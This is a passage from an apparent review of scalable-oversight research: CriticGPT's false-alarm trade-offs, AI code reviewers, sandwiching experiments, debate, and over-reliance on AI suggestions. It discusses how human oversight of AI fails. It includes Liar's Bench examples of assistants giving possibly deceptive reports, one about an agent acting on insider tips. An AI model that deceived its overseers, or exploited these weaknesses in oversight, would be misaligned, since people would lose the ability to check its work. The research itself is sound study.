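5. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest total:

total = reward score + (length modifier × number of highlights)

The length modifier sets how much quality the procedure will give up for another highlight. With three invented candidates, changing it changes the winner:

| Candidate | Reward score | Highlights | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.4 |
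|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.7 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

With a modifier of 0, the procedure picks A, which has the best reward score. At 0.2 it picks B, because B's two extra highlights add 0.4 and its reward score is only 0.3 lower than A's. At 0.4 it picks C, the longest critique, despite its poor reward score.

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length in the search. The standard version of CriticGPT used the 50th percentile, which gave four highlights on average. An operator can change the modifier without retraining the critic, so the same model can flag only likely bugs for one reviewer and every suspected bug for another.

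The search can only filter out false alarms that the reward model scores badly. The reward model learned from contractors, so if they tended to believe a certain kind of false claim, it would probably score such claims well.

### Beyond the critic's own trade-off

McAleese and colleagues plotted how comprehensive each kind of critique was against how well it avoided false alarms and nitpicks. CriticGPT's four length modifiers gave four points that form a Pareto frontier, along which a gain on one measure always means a loss on the other. The human-CriticGPT team was beyond this frontier, meaning its critiques had fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's at the same level of comprehensiveness.

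The team of contractors and CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone and was about as comprehensive. This combination is more interesting than the team's intermediate false-alarm rate by itself. A developer could reduce CriticGPT's false alarms without human help by lowering the length modifier, or get an intermediate rate by giving half the programs to CriticGPT and half to unassisted contractors, but either method would miss more problems. Unassisted contractors still raised the fewest false alarms.

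The evidence for this claim comes from a single team, working with one critic on bugs that an earlier contractor had already caught. Both axes show how often raters preferred one critique to another, so the distance between the team and the frontier can't be converted into a number of false alarms avoided. The vertical axis also combines false alarms with nitpicks, so contractors could have scored higher on it just by deleting trivial comments. However, OpenAI separately reports that the team's critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

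The frontier depends on the critic and how long it searches. A better critic would have a better frontier, so a contractor who improved on CriticGPT in 2024 might add nothing to its successor. The chart also leaves out the cost of human work.

Nobody knows which point on the trade-off is best for training. Testing this would have required collecting separate human feedback at each setting, training a model on each set and comparing the results, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They did improve both measures by choosing which answers to send for review. Among ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, prioritizing those whose critiques had high reward scores made it more likely that the critique had found a problem and reduced the rate of invented problems.

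### Why false alarms are hard to count

To count a false alarm, someone has to show that the reported bug does not exist, which can be harder than confirming a real one. A single input that makes the program fail is often enough to confirm a bug, but ruling one out may require understanding how the program behaves in every relevant case.

In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT reviewed a human-written program that encrypts and decrypts a message. It warned that the program imports its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it discards a tag needed to check that nobody has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. A rater can't tell from the program alone, because they also need to know how similarly named Python libraries work and what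 the tag is for.

Raters also disagree about what counts as a nitpick, because that depends on their sense of which problems matter. When McAleese and colleagues had several contractors rate the same critiques, the contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick.

Scoring a critic against a list of known flaws creates a different error, which is to understate its precision when the list is incomplete. Suppose a contractor inserts one bug into a program that already has two unnoticed bugs. A critic reports all three and also makes one false claim. If the experimenter counts only the inserted bug as real, the critic's precision is 25%, but its true precision is 75%. Such lists do omit real flaws. The contractors who inserted bugs occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

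### What expert-annotated flaws add

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), addresses part of this problem. It contains five datasets of questions with long written solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified the errors in its reasoning.

Earlier experiments mostly scored whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution. Recchia and colleagues point out that this score doesn't show whether the judge found the real error. Suppose a solution goes wrong in its third step and reaches a wrong answer, but the judge rejects it because a critic attacked the fifth step, which is sound. The score counts this as a success. If the error's location is marked, the experimenter can see that the critic missed the real error and raised a false alarm, and that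 the judge believed it.

When most solutions in a test are wrong, a critic that objects to everything can look skilled. Solutions that experts have confirmed correct help identify such a critic, because any serious error it reports in them is a false alarm unless the experts missed something.

The questions also require specialist knowledge, and the errors are serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so there is less room to dispute whether they are nitpicks. But a solution with one marked error may contain others. And for some datasets, Recchia and colleagues had models introduce the flaws, which human experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote, so these may differ from errors that arise naturally.

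### False alarms in working projects

Since 2025, AI reviewers have become common on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it through pull requests. Human or AI reviewers comment on these requests. Studies of these comments cover far more code than the CriticGPT experiments, but they mostly record how developers responded to a comment, not whether it was right.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI tools on 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These figures don't rank the tools by accuracy, because their resolved comments concerned different things and a developer can mark a comment as resolved without agreeing with it. At least 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and from Cursor concerned faulty or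 missing functions, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which often suggested changes to documentation or to the general approach.

The unresolved comments tell more about false alarms. There were 15,652, and only 1,056 of them (7%) received any reply. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of the discussions in which the author of the change had replied:

| What the reply showed | Discussions | Share |
|---|---|---|
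| The developer accepted the comment but did not mark it resolved | 114 | 24% |
| The code was an intentional design decision | 112 | 24% |
| The suggestion was incorrect | 67 | 14% |
| The code already contained the fix | 12 | 3% |
| The developer dismissed the comment as low-value | 11 | 2% |
| Other, such as postponing the change or asking for more discussion | 154 | 33% |

Incorrect suggestions and suggestions that overlooked an existing fix together account for 79 discussions, or 17%. Some discussions of intentional design decisions could also count as false alarms, depending on what counts as a problem. In one case, an AI tool pointed out that an alert stayed on screen until the next page load, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The tool had described the program correctly, but nothing needed fixing. If every such case counts as a false alarm, the share rises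 to 41%. Neither figure applies to AI review comments in general, because the sample leaves out comments that developers resolved or silently ignored.

The projects in that study contained code by both people and AI. The best figures for AI-written code alone come from OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic reviewer built on Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people.

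The remaining 54% of comments on Codex's code were not all false alarms. An author may agree with a comment but postpone the work, or decide that the problem is too small to fix. An unheeded comment may also still be useful. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined developers' replies to comments outside its category of valid, addressed ones, and classed 14% as "prompting reflection", meaning that the comment had started a technical debate. Comments that led to a change were not necessarily right either, since an author may make a harmless edit to end a discussion.

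Much AI-written code has no human reviewer to remove false alarms. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. More than a quarter of the human comments instructed an agent instead of reviewing the code directly.

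### The cost of checking a comment

A false alarm costs most when it takes a long time to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C(verification) is the cost of checking any comment, and C(false alarm) is the further damage that a wrong one does. For example, suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes to fix later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth showing if

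60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) > 0

which means that p, the chance that it is correct, must be above 37.5%. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 62.5%. At 60 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be right only breaks even. A bug that could corrupt a company's records would justify far less certain comments, because C(saved) would be much larger. A comment about a typing mistake in somebody's private notebook might not be worth showing even if it were correct.

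Neither Cynthia and colleagues nor Trębacz and colleagues timed how long developers took to dismiss false comments, so the real value of C(verification) is unknown. Comments from the three tools in the GitHub study averaged 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier dataset of review comments, which suggests that they take longer just to read. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments.

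The closest thing to a measurement of how long checking takes is an anecdote. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz recalls several Codex comments on her own code that at first seemed wrong. She discovered that Codex was right only after investigating for an hour. This is weak evidence of the typical time, but it shows how the time needed for checking can distort the count of false alarms. A developer who gave up after ten minutes would have recorded a correct comment as a false one. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate its reviewer had a similar difficulty, because they were judging comments on code they had not written and did not maintain.

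### What newer critics have changed

CriticGPT saw only a short program, usually the largest block of code in a ChatGPT answer. The Codex reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, found many important problems but raised many false alarms when it had only the changed lines and a default prompt. Being able to read the codebase and run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further.

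GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the codebase, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, but there was still a trade-off between the two. Developers could adjust the balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. Giving the reviewer more computation mostly reduced false alarms, since it caught a large share of the known serious problems even with little computation. That test included only issues that people had already confirmed, so it could not score any new problems the reviewer raised.

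These results, which come from the company that makes the reviewer, support the claim that context and training reduce false alarms. But they can't show how far the rate has fallen since 2024, because Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with GPT-5, not with CriticGPT.

OpenAI now balances missed mistakes against false alarms differently for different uses. For the reviewer that developers see, Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For automatic checks while training a coding model, they prioritize catching mistakes and tolerate more false alarms. An assistant for human reviewers who produce training data falls between the two. Missed bugs end up in the training data, as they would with an automatic check, but a person still has to read every comment.

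Even with access to the whole codebase, an AI reviewer lacks information about what the developers intended. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect AI feedback to missing knowledge of a project's unwritten rules, and 28% to missing code or documentation from outside the pull request. To reduce such errors, 55% used instructions specific to their project or team, and 46% gave the AI access to more code or documentation. A quarter added people's corrections from earlier reviews to the AI's instructions to make dismissed false alarms less likely to recur. Some developers also screened the AI's comments during review to improve precision and avoid friction with colleagues.

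## Whether better critiques lead to better verdicts

The few experiments that measured reviewers' verdicts give AI assistance weaker and more mixed support than those that measured their critiques. A reviewer who has found the real flaws and discarded the false alarms still has to decide how good the answer is, and an ordinary reward model is trained on that decision rather than the critique.

The 60.4% preference for the human-CriticGPT team comes from raters' "overall" scores for the critiques, not the programs. McAleese and colleagues told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. Both test sets contained only buggy programs, so nobody could wrongly reject a correct one. The experiment doesn't show whether contractors with CriticGPT's help would have scored programs more accurately, or picked the better of two programs more often.

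A more complete critique can even lead a reviewer to prefer the worse output. Suppose program A deletes a user's files when a folder name contains a space, and program B has three clumsy variable names. A reviewer working alone notices the bug in A, sees nothing wrong with B and correctly prefers B. A critic then points out the three variable names. The reviewer now knows all the problems in both programs, but will switch to A if they count the problems instead of considering how serious each one is.

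### Choosing between answers

Before Saunders and colleagues asked people to list flaws in summaries, they tried to measure whether reading critiques helped people compare answers and choose the better one. They describe the attempt briefly in an appendix.

The researchers had no answer key, so they used the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the reference answer. They tested whether one person with critiques agreed with the five more often than one person without. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that was within the noise. Assistance also sped up comparisons, but not critique writing. The researchers dropped the experiment because its effects took much more work to detect than those in the flaw-listing task. They do not report how many comparisons they collected or how large either improvement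 was.

A reference made from people's votes makes a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, a reviewer picks it with probability p, and the five-person reference is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, the reviewer agrees with the reference with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If five people each judge a comparison correctly 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A single reviewer with the same 70% accuracy agrees with that vote 63.5% of the time. If critiques raise the reviewer's accuracy to 80%, agreement rises to 70.2%. A ten-point gain in accuracy therefore appears as a gain of less than seven points in agreement, and the researchers need about twice as many comparisons to detect it. They also have to pay five more people to judge every comparison.

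Another weakness of the five-person reference is that it can penalize correct verdicts. If a critique reveals a flaw that most of the five missed, the assisted reviewer will disagree with them and lose credit, even though a critic should be most useful in such cases. This may happen less often with human-written critiques, because they are more likely to mention things that other people notice. Some of their advantage could come from moving a reviewer towards the common opinion instead of the correct one.

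Still, people had rated human-written critiques as helpful much more often than the model's, so the result is what one would expect if better critiques lead to better choices. It isn't good evidence that the model's 2022 critiques were useless for this purpose, because an improvement within the noise could be zero or moderate. But the well-known 50% increase in reported problems comes from a task the researchers chose partly because they expected it to show the effect of assistance most easily.

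Their work on detecting and naming flaws gives some further evidence that more and better comments improve choices. The researchers chose between two summaries according to how severe a problem people saw in the model's comments. Choices were better when people judged the comment that the model predicted would be the most helpful of eight on each summary than when they judged a single ordinary comment. Choices were better still when people judged all eight, but even then they were worse than the discriminator's.

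The gain may also run out when there are more answers to choose from. Using critiques to pick the best of four summaries worked better than picking from two, but picking from eight may have worked worse than picking from four. The results were noisy. One possible reason is that a larger set is more likely to include a bad summary whose flaws the critic fails to name, and this method would choose that summary.

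### Lower scores and more accurate scores

In the main experiment on summaries, reviewers also scored each summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Unassisted reviewers gave the model-written summaries an average of 5.6, and assisted reviewers gave them 4.9. The critic's comments therefore affected reviewers' verdicts as well as the problems they listed. Saunders and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that reviewers' view of the summaries' quality had changed.

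We can't tell whether the lower scores were more accurate, because there was no correct score to compare them with. The 5.6 may have been too generous, or the 4.9 too harsh. The assistance was also one-sided. The researchers made the critic write comments even when a summary was perfect, and reviewers saw up to eight criticisms and no praise. A reviewer might mark down a good summary just because the list was long.

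An average also can't show which summaries lost points. Suppose an unassisted reviewer gives 6 to both an honest summary and a misleading one. With assistance, both scores might fall to 5.3, or the honest summary might stay at 6 while the misleading one falls to 4.6. The average falls by 0.7 either way, but the reviewer has learned to tell the two apart only in the second case.

When RLHF uses a Bradley–Terry reward model, only the difference between two outputs' scores matters, so taking 0.7 off both changes nothing. If assistance lowers every score by the same amount, a reward model trained on the reviewers' preferences learns the same thing it would have learned without assistance. Saunders and colleagues released the ratings and the summaries that people had written to mislead, so other researchers can check whether assistance lowered the scores of misleading summaries more than those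 of honest ones.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

CriticGPT's developers came closest to measuring verdicts when they had contractors take a second look at "flawless" ChatGPT answers. The contractors substantially marked down 24% of the answers when they had a critique, compared with 6% when they didn't. A version of CriticGPT without the search procedure wrote the critiques, one for each answer in a large subset of the training data.

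CriticGPT's selection of answers could explain why contractors were four times as likely to notice a bad answer, even if its critiques had no effect on their judgement. For example, suppose a second contractor working alone would mark down 60 of 1,000 answers rated flawless, or 6%. CriticGPT objects to 200 of the 1,000, including 48 of those 60. Contractors who review the 200 without seeing the critiques would then mark down 48, or 24%, which is four times the 6% rate. To separate the effect of selection from that of the critiques, the researchers could have sent the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors and shown the critiques to only one.

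There was also no reference answer. McAleese and colleagues describe the result as finding hundreds of errors in the training data, but the contractors who confirmed those errors had just read critiques alleging them. They may have accepted some false criticisms, which would make the 24% figure too high, or rejected some correct ones, which would make it too low.

Agreement between reviewers wouldn't show that better critiques lead to better verdicts. In a feasibility study on a single paper, four reviewers who saw the same AI critique reportedly gave nearly identical scores, but a critique that misled all four could have the same effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that existing studies of scientific reviewing do not show that greater agreement among a few reviewers guarantees a correct judgement.

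The result is better evidence that CriticGPT can help a company decide which answers to check again. If the contractors were mostly right, a flagged answer was about four times as likely as an ordinary one to have a serious problem. This worked even though CriticGPT had learned to criticise code and most of the answers were not code.

### People who did better than their chatbot

Verdicts can be scored directly when the questions have known answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used such questions in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where they may be better than their supervisors. The researchers based their experiment on sandwiching, which uses a task where the AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary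 people try to get reliable answers with the AI's help, and the experts only check the results. In this experiment, existing answer keys replaced the experts.

The four-option questions came from two sets. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the whole story.

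The assistant was a chatbot, not a critic. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation whenever they wanted, and they knew it was unreliable. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
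| Chatbot answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the chatbot, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

In the best prompting method, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that a preference model scored highest. People working with the chatbot beat this method by about ten points on both sets, and their own unassisted scores by 18 points on one set and 28 on the other. Few studies of human-AI teams have found such complementarity.

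The experiment had only five participants for each question set. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant from each group, one who scored 84% alone on MMLU and one who scored 89% alone on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI, and these two had outperformed it without help. Excluding them was reasonable for that purpose, but it removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Both also scored higher alone than the other four participants in their group did with the chatbot, even when those four voted.

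The comparison with the chatbot alone is also uncertain because the researchers tested the chatbot on the full question sets but the people on random samples of 100. A chatbot that is right 66% of the time overall could easily score between 56% and 75% on a sample of that size, so some of the ten-point lead might come from easier questions in the samples. Easier questions are less likely to explain the whole lead, since it was the same size on both sets.

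Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real reviewers would not see. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the chatbot, but their assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

The chatbot also made people too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their assisted accuracy of 75.4%. When the four participants' combined vote gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues say their results are not strong enough to justify using the method where the stakes are high.

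### Judging the AI or filling in the gaps

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study reported several ways of testing the chatbot. On MMLU, some asked whether each option was true or false in a new conversation, to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then searched for it. If these techniques produced the gain, people had learned to evaluate an AI's claims.

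Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU results: participants may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. The researchers obtained the transcripts and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The researchers found the same pattern in an unpublished replication by Bowman's team with a stronger model.

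A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Suppose a person knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An unassisted score of 57.2% then implies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If that person accepts the chatbot's direct answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, and the chatbot is right on 57.2% of those questions, their score becomes

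0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

This is almost the same as the 75.4% that participants achieved, and reaching it would take no skill at judging the chatbot's arguments. But the calculation assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that the chatbot is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the others. Both assumptions are optimistic, so simple deference would probably have produced a smaller gain.

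The message counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people ask more about questions they find hard and get more of those wrong. Long conversations could therefore be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, where participants sent almost the same number of messages on questions they got right and wrong. The time limit kept them from knowing the story, so they had little knowledge of their own to use. Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can improve a verdict by checking an AI's claims. It also fits the original reasoning behind critics, because finding a quotation the chatbot has supplied is much easier than searching 5,000 words for the relevant passage.

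People can fill gaps in an AI's knowledge only while they know things it doesn't. As models learn more, fewer such gaps remain, and a person who can't judge the AI's reasoning has less to contribute. Checking a quotation against a text can still work if the AI knows more than the person, as long as the quotation settles the question.

### Two experiments on questions few people could answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The questions required knowledge that most participants didn't have, and each had two options. They chose the questions so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Anyone who always accepted its answers would score 75%.

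In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each option, talked to GPT-3.5, and then gave a final probability. The instructions taught them the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Half of the 192 people first read two arguments that the AI had written, one for each option.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, to 71%, still significantly worse than the AI's 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the AI, but the researchers' planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

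When the AI was wrong, participants who had read the arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate than those who had not, probably in part because they were less inclined to follow the AI. An average participant who started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would have moved to about 83% without the arguments, but to about 74% after reading them.

The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a large benefit there has a small effect on the total. If the entire four-point difference between the groups came from those questions, the gain on them would be 16 points. The researchers found this advantage in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, so it needs further testing. But the group that read both arguments gave less accurate final probabilities, by a standard measure that penalises confident errors and unnecessary doubt.

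The transcripts show that some participants did more than defer to the AI. In 72 cases, a participant correctly answered a question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had caught the AI contradicting itself, combined useful information from several questions, or both. So the techniques from the earlier study sometimes worked, but not often enough to make up for the correct answers that participants rejected.

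In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes per question on web research. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the options.

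The lists of suggested questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the experiment's size and the spread of the scores, the lists are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about two points. However, experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result is better evidence about poor guidance than about guidance in general.

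Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. That group was too small for a precise comparison, and the researchers added it after planning the main experiment. Even so, it suggests that the assisted participants missed an opportunity. If people and the AI are right 73% and 75% of the time and make independent errors, at least one of them will be right on about 93% of questions:

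1 − 0.27 × 0.25 ≈ 0.93

Real errors overlap more than this, but the assisted participants did no better than either source alone. After their research, they were also more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

These experiments do not overturn Bowman and colleagues' result. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects where participants had little knowledge to add, while Bowman and colleagues' participants answered well over half of the MMLU questions correctly by themselves. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people also had only four questions, rather than a hundred, to learn how the AI behaved. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about the wider promise of scalable oversight.

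Reviewers of model outputs may resemble either group. A programmer with five years' experience who reviews a short Python function has knowledge that can correct the AI. The same programmer reviewing code that uses an unfamiliar encryption library is closer to Recchia and colleagues' participants, and may do no better than if they had accepted the AI's verdict.

### Debate as help with a verdict

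Showing people an argument for each option is a simple form of debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Debate gives the judge a reason to doubt each side, whereas a critic only attacks the answer. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer. This supports debate, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score only 50%. A company deciding whether to use debate would want to compare it with an AI that argues for the answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues (2025) knew of no published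 test in which human judges did better with any such oversight method than with a modern frontier model arguing for its own answer. The earlier debate experiments also relied mostly on multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read, which McAleese and colleagues call a toy setting. A reviewer scoring a long program or essay has no pair of options to choose between and may have to weigh several flaws of different severity.

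## What happens when the assistant is wrong

AI assistance can raise reviewers' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI is usually right, reviewers who follow it more often will do better on most items, which can hide the errors they would have caught alone. Shi and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They collected 35,613 judgements of their 3,957 items from 416 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one form of AI assistance, and another three with a second form. Each group's verdict was its most common answer.

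In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, because ranking them or showing Sonnet's confidence can push people towards its top answer. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help people notice when that answer was wrong.

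In the other form, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks and answered each one several times. When most of its answers to a subtask agreed, the rater saw the majority answer as a suggestion they could edit. Otherwise, the rater had to supply the answer.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Shi and colleagues also had Sonnet and Gemini answer every item by themselves, and used four quantities to compare them with the raters:

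- The opportunity is the share of all items on which the raters are right and the AI is wrong.
- The risk is the share of all items on which the raters are wrong and the AI is right.
- q₀ is the raters' accuracy on the items that the AI gets wrong.
- q₁ is the raters' accuracy on the items that the AI gets right.

The raters' overall accuracy is an average of q₀ and q₁, weighted by how often the AI is wrong or right:

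accuracy = P(AI wrong) × q₀ + P(AI right) × q₁

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. For raters working alone, the formula gives

0.347 × 36.7% + 0.653 × 76.2% ≈ 62.5%

and for raters with Sonnet's candidate answers it gives

0.347 × 20.6% + 0.653 × 83.5% ≈ 61.7%

Assisted raters corrected about 280 of Sonnet's errors, compared with about 500 for raters working alone. They made up for most of this loss with about 190 more correct verdicts on items that Sonnet also got right, so the overall change was only 0.8 points.

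Subtasks had the same two effects, except that the gain was larger than the loss. In this table, the q₁ values follow from the published totals:

| | Raters alone | Assisted raters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers (Sonnet)** | | | |
| Sonnet wrong (34.7% of items) | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| Sonnet right (65.3%) | 76.2% | 83.5% | +7.3 |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 |
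| **Subtasks (Gemini)** | | | |
| Gemini wrong (36.6% of items) | 36.2% | 21.8% | −14.4 |
| Gemini right (63.4%) | 77.7% | 89.2% | +11.5 |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% | +2.0 |

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, raters with candidate answers were wrong 79.4% of the time and raters working alone were wrong 63.3% of the time. Most of the assisted raters' errors were not over-reliance, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. The 16.1-point difference is a better estimate than the 79.4% error rate of how much harm the assistance did.

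Raters with subtasks scored 64.5%, slightly more than both Gemini alone (63.4%) and raters alone (62.5%). This is complementarity by the usual definition, although Sonnet alone scored higher, at 65.3%. A team beats the AI when the opportunity (the share of cases where only the human is right) is larger than the risk (the share where only the AI is right). Subtasks reduced the opportunity from 13.2% to about 8.0%, but they reduced the risk more, from 14.2% to about 6.8%. So a team can achieve complementarity even though its human members catch far fewer of the AI's errors than they would alone.

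Whether assistance raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of items it gets wrong, and the changes in the table stay the same, candidate answers help overall when

7.3 × (1 − w) > 16.1 × w

which means that w must be below about 31%. For subtasks, the limit is about 44%. Sonnet's error rate was just above its limit and Gemini's was below its own, which is why one total fell and the other rose.

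If the AI were wrong on only 5% of items, candidate answers would raise the raters' accuracy by about six points. But in 1,000 items with 50 AI errors, raters working alone would catch about 18 of the errors and assisted raters about 10. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the main reason to pay a reviewer is to catch the other 5%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance was working well, even though its reviewers were catching fewer errors. This calculation may also overstate the benefit of assistance, since people might trust a more accurate AI more.

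The lost corrections are hard to replace with a second AI. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the raters overall. Gemini and Sonnet tended to fail on the same items. Always picking the better of Sonnet's answer and the raters' would give 78.0% accuracy if the raters worked alone, but only about 72% if they had seen Sonnet's candidate answers.

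### How raters came to follow wrong suggestions

The list of candidate answers often included the right one. Raters judged whether an AI assistant's final message was deceptive on Liar's Bench, and which of two replies a user had preferred on Attune. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also listed, raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

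Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, but they may have been able to tell from the reasons it gave for each. In one Liar's Bench conversation, an assistant gives a user an answer about eating disorders that assumes the user is male. When the user asks about their gender, the assistant replies that it has no information about it. The reference answer is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's reason for "not deceptive" was that the assistant had correctly said it didn't have the information. Its reason for "deceptive" began with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

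In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the AI argued for each option, whereas Sonnet sometimes gave only a weak reason for the answer it didn't favour. This difference may explain why candidate answers did not protect people as the paired arguments seemed to.

Some raters followed Sonnet despite having doubts. In another item, an AI agent buys shares after several insider tips, then reports to its manager that it considered the tips but did not act directly on them. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, because it discloses the tips. Three unassisted raters got this right, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three raters with candidate answers all agreed with Sonnet that the report was deceptive, but their confidence was only 50%, 25% and 50%.

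Subtasks were meant to direct people to the parts of a question where the AI was unsure, but Gemini often answered every subtask itself. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, it answered 96% of subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly checked its work. On one Attune item, every subtask supported the same wrong reply, so working through them only repeated Gemini's choice.

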